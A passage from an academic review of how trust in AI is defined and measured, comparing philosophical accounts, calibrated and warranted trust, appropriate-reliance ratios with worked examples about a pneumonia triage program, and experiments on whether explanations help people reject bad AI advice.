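- *Accounting for distrust.* Distrust is more than the absence of trust. On Katherine Hawley's account, we distrust people when we think they have a commitment and do not rely on them to meet it. If they have made no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate.

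Viehoff thinks critics cannot fairly accuse a definition of changing the subject if it meets most of these tests. The tests are provisional, and we could drop one if the resulting concept served us better.

Viehoff uses them to compare accounts that restrict trust to agents, such as Baier's, with accounts that extend it to objects, such as Nguyen's, and finds neither clearly better. The emotional test does not settle the question. It seems to give Baier some support, since a rope cannot betray anyone, but failed trust between people need not feel like betrayal either. Viehoff is only slightly annoyed when a student misses an online office hour, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels more than disappointment. Both cases involve an unexpected reversal, which objects can cause as well as people. Nguyen's account has more difficulty with the people of Königsberg, who supposedly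 relied on Immanuel Kant's punctual daily walk. Baier used them as an example of reliance without trust, but on Nguyen's account they trusted Kant as soon as they stopped thinking about whether he would appear.

None of the four tests requires trust to save attention, so it is worth asking of each proposal whether it keeps this benefit too.

### Calibrated trust

The most common definition of trust in automation research comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines it as an attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals. The paper places trust in a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and other factors can always intervene between them, as when operators trust a system but have no time to switch it on.

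Lee and See want trust to match what the system can do, which they call *calibration*. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, which leads to misuse. They give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. People may also trust a system less than its capabilities warrant and refuse to use it when it would have helped them, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

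Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong for particular cases. Suppose the pneumonia program gives the right recommendation for 85 patients in 100 and a doctor has exactly that much confidence in it. The doctor may still send an asthmatic patient home, because that confidence is the same for every patient. Lee and See therefore add two qualities to calibration. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an update makes the program much worse and the doctor's trust hardly changes, that trust has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust follows particular functions of the system, or changes in its capability from one moment to the next. With enough specificity, the doctor would trust the program for most patients but distrust it for asthmatics.

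This account does well on most of Viehoff's tests. It separates trust from reliance and explains how one leads to the other. It also leaves room for feelings, since Lee and See describe an attitude as an emotional evaluation of beliefs. It does worse on distrust, which Lee and See define as any trust that falls short of the system's capabilities. By that definition, a doctor who has great confidence in a program distrusts it if the program is even better than she thinks, while deep suspicion of a useless program is perfectly calibrated.

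Lee and See also expect trust to save effort by replacing supervision when people can't observe a system directly. But people need information to calibrate their trust. Lee and See divide it into what the system does (*performance*), how it works (*process*) and why its designers built it (*purpose*). An explanation of the program's output is information about process. If the doctor must keep collecting such information to keep their trust calibrated, trust no longer replaces supervision.

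Lee and See report a result suggesting that trusting people may not be careless. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. But the scale measures a general tendency, which may not predict how someone behaves after years with one system they have come to trust.

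### Trust in a contract, and whether it is warranted

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep a particular *contract*, meaning any behaviour that users expect of it, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, users might expect the program to estimate risk correctly for adults without asthma, to be equally accurate for men and women, or to keep records private. A person trusts the system to keep a contract if they believe it can do so and accept being vulnerable to what it does, which requires that they see some risk.

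Jacovi and colleagues' account of trusting a model to be correct shows why the contract matters. They conclude that this trust depends on knowing the patterns that separate the model's correct outputs from its mistakes, and not on its average performance. For example, a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time does no better than a coin flip. But if users learn from an explanation that it is usually right about one group of people and usually wrong about another, they can anticipate when it will be right, even though its accuracy has not changed.

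Ferrario and Loi took from them the idea of *warranted* trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. Suppose a company builds an accurate model and gives it an attractive interface. If users trust the model because of the interface, their trust is unwarranted, even though the model is trustworthy. The company could make the model worse without affecting their trust, whereas trust caused by the model's performance should fall when its performance does.

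Jacovi and colleagues turn this into an experiment with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

How much people's trust changes when a program's reliability changes indicates how far that trust was warranted. A hospital could, for example, let doctors work with the pneumonia program for a month and then replace it with a version that has the same interface but makes twice as many errors. If the doctors trusted both versions equally, their trust was based on something other than the program's quality.

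Such an experiment would be difficult to run. Nobody could ethically give doctors a deliberately weakened program for real patients. If they used old records, the doctors would have nothing at stake, and on this definition there would be no trust to measure. Paying them for correct answers might restore some of the risk. A doctor may also have come to trust the program because it performed well for years, and then stopped questioning it. If the experimenter weakens it then, the doctor may not notice for some time, and their trust will appear unwarranted in the test even though good performance originally caused it. Trust can keep following the program's quality only if someone keeps noticing that quality, and a person who trusts in Nguyen's sense, as an unquestioning attitude, is disposed not to.

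Warranted trust is also not always calibrated, nor is calibrated trust always warranted. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), warranted trust will mostly be appropriate, but trust can be appropriate without being warranted. For example, a doctor impressed by a program's interface might happen to place an amount of trust in it that exactly matches its reliability. Ferrario and Loi describe the opposite case, in which a physician stops validating a system's outputs because a new function shows summary statistics of its training data. They count this trust as warranted but not justified, and the physician now trusts the system too much.

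Jacovi and colleagues also count an explanation as successful when it produces warranted *distrust*. By that standard, the list that showed asthma lowering a patient's risk would have succeeded if doctors had thought about it and become suspicious.

### The case for speaking only of reliance

If trust in AI needs so many qualifications, it may be better to speak only of reliance, as Tropmann-Frick and colleagues propose. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) objects to the recommendation of a relationship of trust with AI by the European Commission's expert group on AI. Affective accounts of trust require the trusted party to have emotions, and normative accounts require it to be responsible for its actions. AI meets neither condition. It does meet the conditions of the "rational" account, which treats trust as a calculation about how someone will perform, but Ryan argues that this is only a form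 of reliance. Calling AI trustworthy also encourages people to think of it as human and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it.

*Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) argues that doctors and patients can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it. DeCamp and Tilburt call trust in AI a "category error", and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who belonged to the Commission's expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". These critics think AI is not the kind of thing that can be either trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) traces such objections to accounts of trust like Baier's, which require motives, goodwill or moral obligations that AI systems lack.

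If they are right, nobody should ask a doctor to trust the pneumonia program, and the doctor can rely on it while examining every explanation. But replacing the word "trust" with "reliance" does not change how the doctor thinks. Explanations would then conflict with *unquestioning reliance*, with the same consequences for the next asthmatic patient.

Viehoff adds that the strongest worry about extending the word "trust" to AI is that people may use it inconsistently, applying it in a wide sense while keeping feelings and expectations that are appropriate only toward people. If everyone understood which sense they were using, either sense would work. Viehoff also points out that if we can't trust AI, we can't distrust it either, and people may want to say they distrust a system that sends sick patients home.

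Zanotti and colleagues keep the word for a different reason. They accept that current AI has no motives or obligations, but they want a notion that covers ethical matters as well as reliability, and they think "trustworthy" can do this. In the European guidelines, technical robustness and safety is only one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI; others include privacy, transparency, fairness and human oversight. An algorithm for detecting skin cancer may perform very well in tests yet do much worse on dark skin because its training data included too few examples of it. It may also be unclear who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

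They therefore treat trust in AI and trust between people as two notions with a common core. Both require reliability and something beyond it, and both help people who are vulnerable. If I ask a colleague to hold a rickety ladder, I rely on their grip and also on their moral obligation not to let me fall on purpose. That obligation gives me some assurance, although I could still get hurt. For AI, the values and constraints that people build into the system provide the corresponding assurance.

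This answers the charge of nonsense well and clearly distinguishes trustworthy AI from merely reliable AI. But it mainly describes what a system should be like, whereas the conflict concerns the user's attitude. A program could meet all seven requirements whether or not the doctors who use it ever question it. Since one requirement is human oversight, a trustworthy system in this sense seems to need someone to keep watching it.

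### Appropriate reliance and its two ratios

Researchers who want to measure behaviour can study *appropriate reliance* without settling the dispute about "trust". Schemmer and colleagues, whose 2023 measures of it are the most widely used, describe it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

Their measures require each person to decide twice. The doctor first chooses between home and the ward alone, then sees the program's recommendation, and then makes a final choice. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) concerns cases in which the doctor was wrong at first and the program was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) concerns cases in which the doctor was right at first and the program was wrong. In the case-by-case definitions that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, the ratios are:

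RAIR = cases in which the person switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right

RSR = cases in which the person keeps their own correct answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Both ratios run from 0 to 1. A doctor who always defers to the program has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while a doctor who always ignores it has the opposite scores. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI in decision-making, Schemmer and colleagues treat the appropriateness of reliance as the pair of ratios. Either ratio alone would give a perfect score to one of these doctors, though neither thinks about the advice.

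The ratios leave out every case in which the doctor and the program agree from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) explains that such cases do not clearly show reliance, since the doctor might have reached the same decision without advice. But the ratios therefore miss some valuable explanations, such as one that makes the doctor reconsider when both would send an asthmatic patient home.

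In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found three views of what it is, with different names for the same behaviour. Ten experiments took the *traditional* view, which is based only on whether the advice and the final decision were correct. Another ten took the *appropriateness* view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two took the *dominance* view of Cabitza and colleagues, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

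| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
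| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

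The definitions classify the same behavior differently. Under the traditional view, a person who takes correct advice after a wrong first decision is relying appropriately, but under the dominance view this is "beneficial over-reliance". The traditional view also counts people as relying on advice when they may not have relied on anything. If a doctor never looks at the program and makes the same mistake as it does, this counts as over-reliance. The appropriateness view avoids this problem, so the ratios are the better measure of whether someone can tell good advice from bad.

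Raees and Papangelis warn that the measures have had limited testing. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and 7 used simulated AI. Most research on these measures also uses tasks with a fixed correct answer that people can accept or reject. Appropriate reliance is harder to define for a system that drafts a letter or suggests several treatment plans.

### When checking is better than deferring

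We can use the ratios to work out when a doctor should monitor the program. Suppose that in 100 cases the doctor's first decision and the program's recommendation are both right in 65, only the program is right in 20, only the doctor is right in 5, and neither is right in 10. Alone, the doctor would be right 70 times and the program 85 times. Suppose also that checking never leads the doctor to abandon a correct decision that the program agrees with, or to reach the right decision when both were wrong.

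| Who is right at first | Cases | Correct if the doctor ignores the program | Correct if the doctor always defers | Correct if the doctor checks, with both ratios at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Only the program | 20 | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| Only the doctor | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **85** | **85** |

A doctor who checks the program's recommendations with both ratios at 0.8 makes the right choice in four out of five disagreements, but does no better overall than one who always defers to the program. The doctor who checks catches four of the program's errors but also rejects four good recommendations, and spends time checking for every patient.

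In general, the checking doctor is right in 65 + 20·RAIR + 5·RSR cases. Checking wins if this is more than 85, which means:

20·RAIR + 5·RSR > 20

We can rewrite this as 5·RSR > 20·(1 − RAIR). The left side is the number of program errors the doctor corrects, and the right side is the number of good recommendations the doctor rejects. Even if the doctor never accepts bad advice in these cases (RSR = 1), RAIR must be above 0.75 for checking to correct more errors than it introduces. With perfect judgement, the total would rise only to 90.

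The condition becomes stricter as the program improves. Suppose engineers correct four of the five errors that only the doctor would have noticed. The condition is then 20·RAIR + RSR > 20, so a doctor with an RSR of 1 needs a RAIR above 0.95. Doctors who use a good program therefore have a real reason to stop checking it, even if they are neither lazy nor too trusting of machines.

In this example, a doctor who cannot tell good advice from bad should always defer to the program. Suppose the doctor settles each disagreement at random, following the program with probability *p*. RAIR is then *p* and RSR is 1 − *p*, so they add up to 1, and the expected number of correct decisions is 70 + 15*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1. Anything that merely makes the doctor more willing to follow the program will raise RAIR and lower RSR by the same amount. Only a sum above 1 shows that the doctor can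 tell good advice from bad, and even a sum of 1.6, with each measure at 0.8, gives only as many correct decisions as always following the program.

Checking must also be worth the time it takes. If RAIR rises to 0.9 while RSR stays at 0.8, the total is 87, so the hospital gets one more correct decision for every 50 patients checked. That may be worthwhile in an emergency department but not for a program that sorts referral letters. With only two options, the doctor and the program disagree in 25 of the 100 cases, but the doctor has to think about all 100 patients to find those 25. Not checking therefore saves the time spent on every patient, not only on the 25.

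So far the calculation has treated all errors as equal. If following the program's bad advice does four times as much harm as rejecting its good advice, each program error the doctor corrects counts four times, and the condition becomes 20·RSR > 20·(1 − RAIR), or RAIR + RSR > 1. Checking is then better than deferring if the doctor has any ability to tell good advice from bad, ignoring the time checking takes. This is a strong argument for monitoring a program when its errors could kill patients and rejecting its good advice would mean only a night on the ward.

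It also helps if the program's errors are concentrated in a group the doctor can recognise. Suppose 10 of the 100 patients have asthma. The doctor alone is right about 4 of them, and the program alone is right about 1. Among the other 90, the doctor alone is right about 1 and the program alone about 19. With both ratios at 0.8, checking just the asthmatics adds 3.2 correct decisions and loses 0.2, for a total of 88. Checking the other 90 as well would bring the total back to 85. The best policy is therefore to check the program's decisions about asthmatics and defer to it about everyone else, which is consistent with Lee and See's concept of specific trust.

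### How the doctor can tell good advice from bad

As a definition of *trust*, appropriate reliance does badly on Viehoff's tests. It describes a pattern of behaviour, so it can't separate trust from reliance. A doctor who is suspicious of every recommendation but judges each one correctly would have perfect ratios, yet it would be odd to say the doctor trusts the program completely. The definition is more convincing as a *replacement* for trust, if hospitals decide that their real goal was good decisions.

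Even then, the doctor cannot simply follow the advice when it is right, because only the researcher who calculates the ratios has the correct answers. The doctor needs some sign that a particular recommendation is wrong, and an explanation is supposed to provide it. Experiments suggest that explanations often fail to do this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the effect of explanations on following the AI's advice did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR.

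A doctor who checks every explanation for signs of error uses up the attention that trust would have saved. A rule such as "check the asthmatics" would save most of that attention, but someone must first examine the program closely enough to discover the rule. Even with the rule, one patient without asthma in the example would go to the wrong place, because the doctor would defer to the program and not read the explanation that might have revealed the mistake. The redefinition therefore removes the contradiction between trust and scrutiny, but the doctor still has the practical problem of recognising which recommendations need questioning without questioning them all.

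## Experiments on whether explanations improve reliance

An explanation should help the doctor tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Researchers have run many experiments to test this, but they have measured different outcomes and often called all of them trust. Suppose a hospital adds explanations to the pneumonia program. The doctors may then say in a questionnaire that they trust it more (*reported trust*), follow its recommendations more often (*agreement*), or accept more of its good recommendations and reject more of its bad ones (*appropriate reliance*). More trust and more agreement help patients only when the program is right.

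### How the three outcomes come apart

Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, measured all three outcomes in one experiment. Their 57 participants, who all had some experience with AI, checked 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system was right about 14 and wrong about 6. The researchers chose cases in which the system's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right, so participants could not just follow the system when its confidence was high.

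One group saw only the system's verdict. Another had a dashboard that explained what had most affected the verdict and what change would have reversed it. A third group could question a chatbot that put the same explanations into sentences. Participants judged each alert before and after using these tools, so the researchers could calculate both ratios of appropriate reliance, RAIR and RSR, which measure how often people take good advice and resist bad advice, respectively.

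| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The two groups with explanations reported almost the same trust, 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chatbot. But when participants were right and the system was wrong, dashboard users kept their own answer 29% of the time and chatbot users 11%.

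Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well people judged the advice. It rose in both groups with explanations, but accepting every verdict would have given the right answer for 70% of the alerts. Dashboard users did slightly better than that and chatbot users about the same, so most of the improvement could have come from following the system more often.

The ratios suggest that participants were worse at telling good advice from bad when they had explanations. RAIR and RSR add up to 1 for someone who settles disagreements at random, but here the sum was 0.92 without explanations, 0.79 with the dashboard and 0.59 with the chatbot. Taken literally, these figures mean that in disagreements, chatbot users switched to the system's answer about half the time when it was right and almost nine times in ten when it was wrong. I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because each group had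 only 19 people and each person's RSR depended on at most six alerts. The statistical tests compared all three groups at once, so they do not establish that the chatbot was worse than the dashboard.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept and that participants checked the evidence less. This is plausible, but they measured participants' decisions, not how closely participants looked at the evidence.

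### Explanations and reported trust

The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* provides the broadest evidence on reported trust. Atf and Lewis found 1,305 records published between 2017 and 2024 and kept 90 studies. The average correlation between explainability and trust was weak, at about 0.2, which means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust. Results varied much more between studies than chance would produce. Based on the variation they report, the correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4.

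This figure concerns people's opinions of a system rather than how they use it. Of the 90 studies, 60 measured trust mainly with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. The average does not separate trust in good systems from trust in bad ones, so a higher correlation would not necessarily be better. The correlation also does not show the direction of influence, since people who already trust a system may find its explanations clearer.

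People can trust a system for reasons that have little to do with how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Cech and Wagner in which residents of a Vienna district helped design a tool that showed their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how the tool calculated the figures, but the explanation had little effect on their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company.

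Individual experiments on reported trust have given mixed results. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), people reviewed loan applications with the help of two AI models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Participants received no explanation, a list of important features, a more detailed explanation, or an interactive one they could question. Average trust on a five-point scale rose across these conditions, from 2.98 to 3.51, 3.87 and 4.22.

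The study had only 15 participants, or about four for each type of explanation, so one or two unusually trusting people could have greatly changed the averages that appear to strongly support explanations. Sunny also observed that people were more willing to accept the bad model if they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. That would be worrying if it held in larger studies, because answering questions does not make a model that is wrong about a third of the time any safer to follow. The software recorded participants' decisions, but the published results are ratings, so they don't show whether anyone relied on the better model more appropriately.

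A larger study found no increase in trust. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) asked 196 people to imagine running a company and having to choose an AI system to recognise handwritten numbers. Everyone first compared two models by their accuracy figures. One model scored 99% on one set of images but 80% on another, a gap that can mean a model has memorised its examples. The other scored 95% and 90%, and participants sensibly rated it as more trustworthy.

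About half of them then compared two more models using a visual explanation. It combined a global explanation, which mapped the whole dataset and marked the model's uncertain cases, with a few individual images that the model had labelled certain or uncertain. The two models were equally accurate, but one was uncertain much less often, and participants trusted it more. People can therefore use such explanations to tell a better model from a worse one, though participants had also done this with two percentages for each model. Those who saw the pictures were no more satisfied and reported no more trust than those who saw only the numbers.

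The questionnaire in this study asked whether participants trusted the *explanation*, with statements such as "This explanation is reliable". People could distrust a confusing picture and still trust the model behind it, or the other way round. Some participants found the picture confusing, particularly its background colours. When asked what had decided their ratings, 36 people named the number of uncertain points on the map and 29 named the individual images, so neither the global nor the local part was clearly more useful. Participants received no advice to accept or reject, so the study has no result on agreement or reliance.

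### Agreement with right and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in years of experiments that seemed to show explanations improved decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI was right 87% of the time, and people with the AI's help reached 75%. Anything that made people follow such an AI more often would have improved their results, even if they could not tell its good advice from its bad.

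Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI's advice, shown with its level of confidence, helped in all three tasks. Adding explanations did not measurably improve results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

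The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could get these reviews right on their own, and they learned after each answer whether they had been correct. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. An emergency doctor lacks this immediate feedback and may not learn for days, if at all, what happened to a patient they sent home.

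*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) investigates why explanations might make people accept bad advice. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars cost more than $15,000. An AI then gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs. The AI also showed 102 of them how features of the car had affected its estimate. The model was originally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until it was right only half the time. Participants were not told how well they were doing.

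Over the 12 tasks, people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one about once on average and corrected a wrong answer with its help 0.6 times, so the AI did more harm than good. Afterwards they rated the AI's transparency, its competence and its responsibility for the results. People who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible, and those who thought it more competent or more responsible gave up more right answers. But among people with similar views of its competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer right answers.

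Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the conflict Narayanan and Tan describe. Understanding the AI seems to help people resist bad advice, but the trust that comes with understanding seems to make them accept it. The result about responsibility also fits Narayanan and Tan's example of Zoe, a clinician who has less reason to check her prescription tool if a regulator limits her liability.

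However, the evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appears. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but they could not assign who found the AI transparent or competent. They measured these attitudes after the tasks, so people may have called the AI competent because they had just followed it. The explanations themselves made little difference. Their correlation with giving up right answers was only 0.105, below the roughly 0.14 needed for statistical significance with 200 participants. The study is therefore better evidence about the attitudes of people who follow bad advice than about whether explanations cause them to follow it. Matschak and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not directly measure how carefully people thought about the explanations.

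### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. These reasons are justifications in Miller's sense, not accounts of how the model arrived at its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested their effect on 308 people. With help from an imaginary model called Theta, each participant answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta answered half the questions correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

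The researchers prepared the responses in 2024 with ChatGPT and Perplexity. To get an explanation for a wrong answer, they asked ChatGPT why that answer was correct, so these explanations are good examples of fluent AI-generated arguments for false claims.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
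| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Quality of reasons for a right answer (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Quality of reasons for a wrong answer (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Had a further question after a right answer | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| Had a further question after a wrong answer | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

When Theta gave no explanations or sources, participants agreed with its wrong answers more often than with its right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's mistakes often matched what participants already believed.

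Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 5. Since Theta was right half the time, this made participants slightly more accurate overall, at about 48% instead of 45%. If the effects stayed the same for a model that was right nine times in ten, explanations would raise accuracy by about 9 points. A hospital that measured only accuracy could easily miss that explanations also made people more likely to believe the model's mistakes.

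Participants rated the explanations for right answers 5.52 out of 7 on average and those for wrong answers 5.51, so on average the explanations gave them no sign of which answers to doubt. About two thirds of participants had a further question for Theta when it gave no explanation, but only 28% did when it gave one, whether the answer was right or wrong. We would expect this drop if explanations encouraged trust in C. Thi Nguyen's sense. But people also stop asking when they think they have their answer, so the result doesn't show that participants had come to trust Theta in this way.

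Sources worked better than explanations. They raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points, probably partly because people could compare the sources with the answer. In fact, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the links contradicted it. But when Theta gave both sources and an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when it gave neither.

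Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. ChatGPT had contradicted itself in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. For example, it argued that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The researchers had not planted these contradictions, and with only three such questions, other differences between the questions could explain the result. Still, it suggests that at least some participants read the explanations closely enough to notice a mistake. It also means that consistent explanations for wrong answers are the most dangerous, and better language models may produce more of these when they are wrong.

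### Counting the effects on appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and counted seven positive effects, five negative ones and six cases with no clear effect. These counts cover everything researchers tried or varied, including second opinions, harder tasks and a bad first impression of the system, so they don't measure the effect of explanations alone.

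Their list of individual interventions is more useful. The "no effect" group includes explanations that show similar examples, explanations that list important features, like the one in the pneumonia program, and statements of how uncertain the AI is. The positive group includes explanations in the form of a logical deduction and methods that make people think before they accept advice. Each entry rests on one to three experiments, so the list is a rough guide at best. "No effect" may also mean that two opposite changes cancelled out, for example when explanations make people accept more good advice and more bad advice.

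The two kinds of pooled evidence are compatible, because explanations can make people say they trust AI slightly more, as the meta-analysis found, without making them better at deciding when to follow it.

### Whether people want to see explanations

An explanation cannot improve a person's decision if they never look at it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened at least one source in only about a quarter of the tasks that offered any. Sources still improved participants' answers, perhaps partly because those who opened them found mistakes.

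*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied whether people choose to see explanations. Participants acted as loan officers and decided who should receive a real $10,000 loan. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, they chose between two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could.

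Participants who would earn a bonus if the borrower repaid the loan were more likely than others to look at the ratings but also more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they knew that these might mention race or gender. When Chan hid the demographic information or presented the explanations as purely financial, the difference faded. Participants seem to have avoided explanations that might make a profitable decision feel wrong. They had some reason to expect this, since people who learned that the AI had marked down non-white or female borrowers were more likely to overrule it.

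In a second experiment, Chan asked how much people would pay for an explanation. An AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had not worked for two years. Participants first said what they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable. If the AI had based its rating on the gap, the rating was probably mistaken; otherwise, participants had no such reason to doubt it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researcher took them through the reasoning step by step, and then by 23.7%.

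The same mistake could easily happen in the emergency department. A doctor who knows that asthmatics with pneumonia usually get intensive treatment has the knowledge to spot the flaw in the program's explanation. Chan's result suggests that such a doctor may think "I already know about asthma" and not bother to look at it.

These experiments also show that people can ignore explanations for reasons other than trust in the AI. The loan officers who avoided the explanations may have suspected that the AI was biased. We therefore cannot assume that a doctor who doesn't read explanations trusts the program, or that making doctors trust it less would make them read more of them.

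### Novices and short tasks

Most of these experiments, and nearly all of those that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, tested people with no special knowledge of the task. Novices may accept a bad explanation because they do not know enough to see its flaws, whereas the trained clinicians in the study of skin images were harder to persuade.

Expertise may not always protect people, though. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on research from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. The research suggests that AI systems that explain their reasoning may lead to worse decisions than systems that only make a recommendation. Judging whether a proposal is promising is perhaps more like guessing the price of a car than reading a scan, because even an expert has few firm facts to check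 the argument against.

The experiments were also short. Participants spent about 14 minutes on the 12 car prices, a typical session with Theta lasted 15 minutes, and the book and beer reviews took about 13. A doctor, like C. Thi Nguyen's novice climber, might need long experience of the pneumonia program before they stopped thinking about its mistakes. Someone who accepts bad advice from an AI they started using ten minutes ago may be in a hurry, unsure of their own answer or unable to see the problem. They have not had time to develop the kind of trust that worries Narayanan and Tan. Short experiments might therefore underestimate how much trust reduces scrutiny in real work. They might also miss what doctors learn about a program's weaknesses from using it every day.

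Few studies measure what people do with an explanation, and this is the most important gap. Raees and Papangelis complain that researchers introduce methods to make users think harder but barely measure how users engage with those methods. People who accept a wrong answer after seeing an explanation may have ignored the explanation, read it and been convinced, or spotted the flaw in it and decided that the AI probably knew better. All three cases produce the same RSR, but only in the first did people fail to examine the explanation.

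### What a direct test would have to measure

To test whether people can trust a program and still scrutinize it, researchers would have to measure trust, scrutiny and decision quality in the same people at the same time. None of the experiments described here does this. A suitable test could have doctors use the pneumonia program to judge cases from old patient records, and pay them for correct decisions.

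To measure trust as an unquestioning attitude, researchers would need more than questionnaires. They could give doctors reasons for doubt of different strengths, from a slightly odd blood pressure reading to a patient who can hardly breathe, and record when each doctor begins to question the program's recommendation. People with an unquestioning attitude need a stronger reason to start questioning, so a doctor who questions the recommendation only in the most alarming cases trusts the program more than one who questions it because of the blood pressure reading. This part of the test should use recommendations without explanations, because otherwise the researchers would be using the same behaviour to measure both trust and scrutiny.

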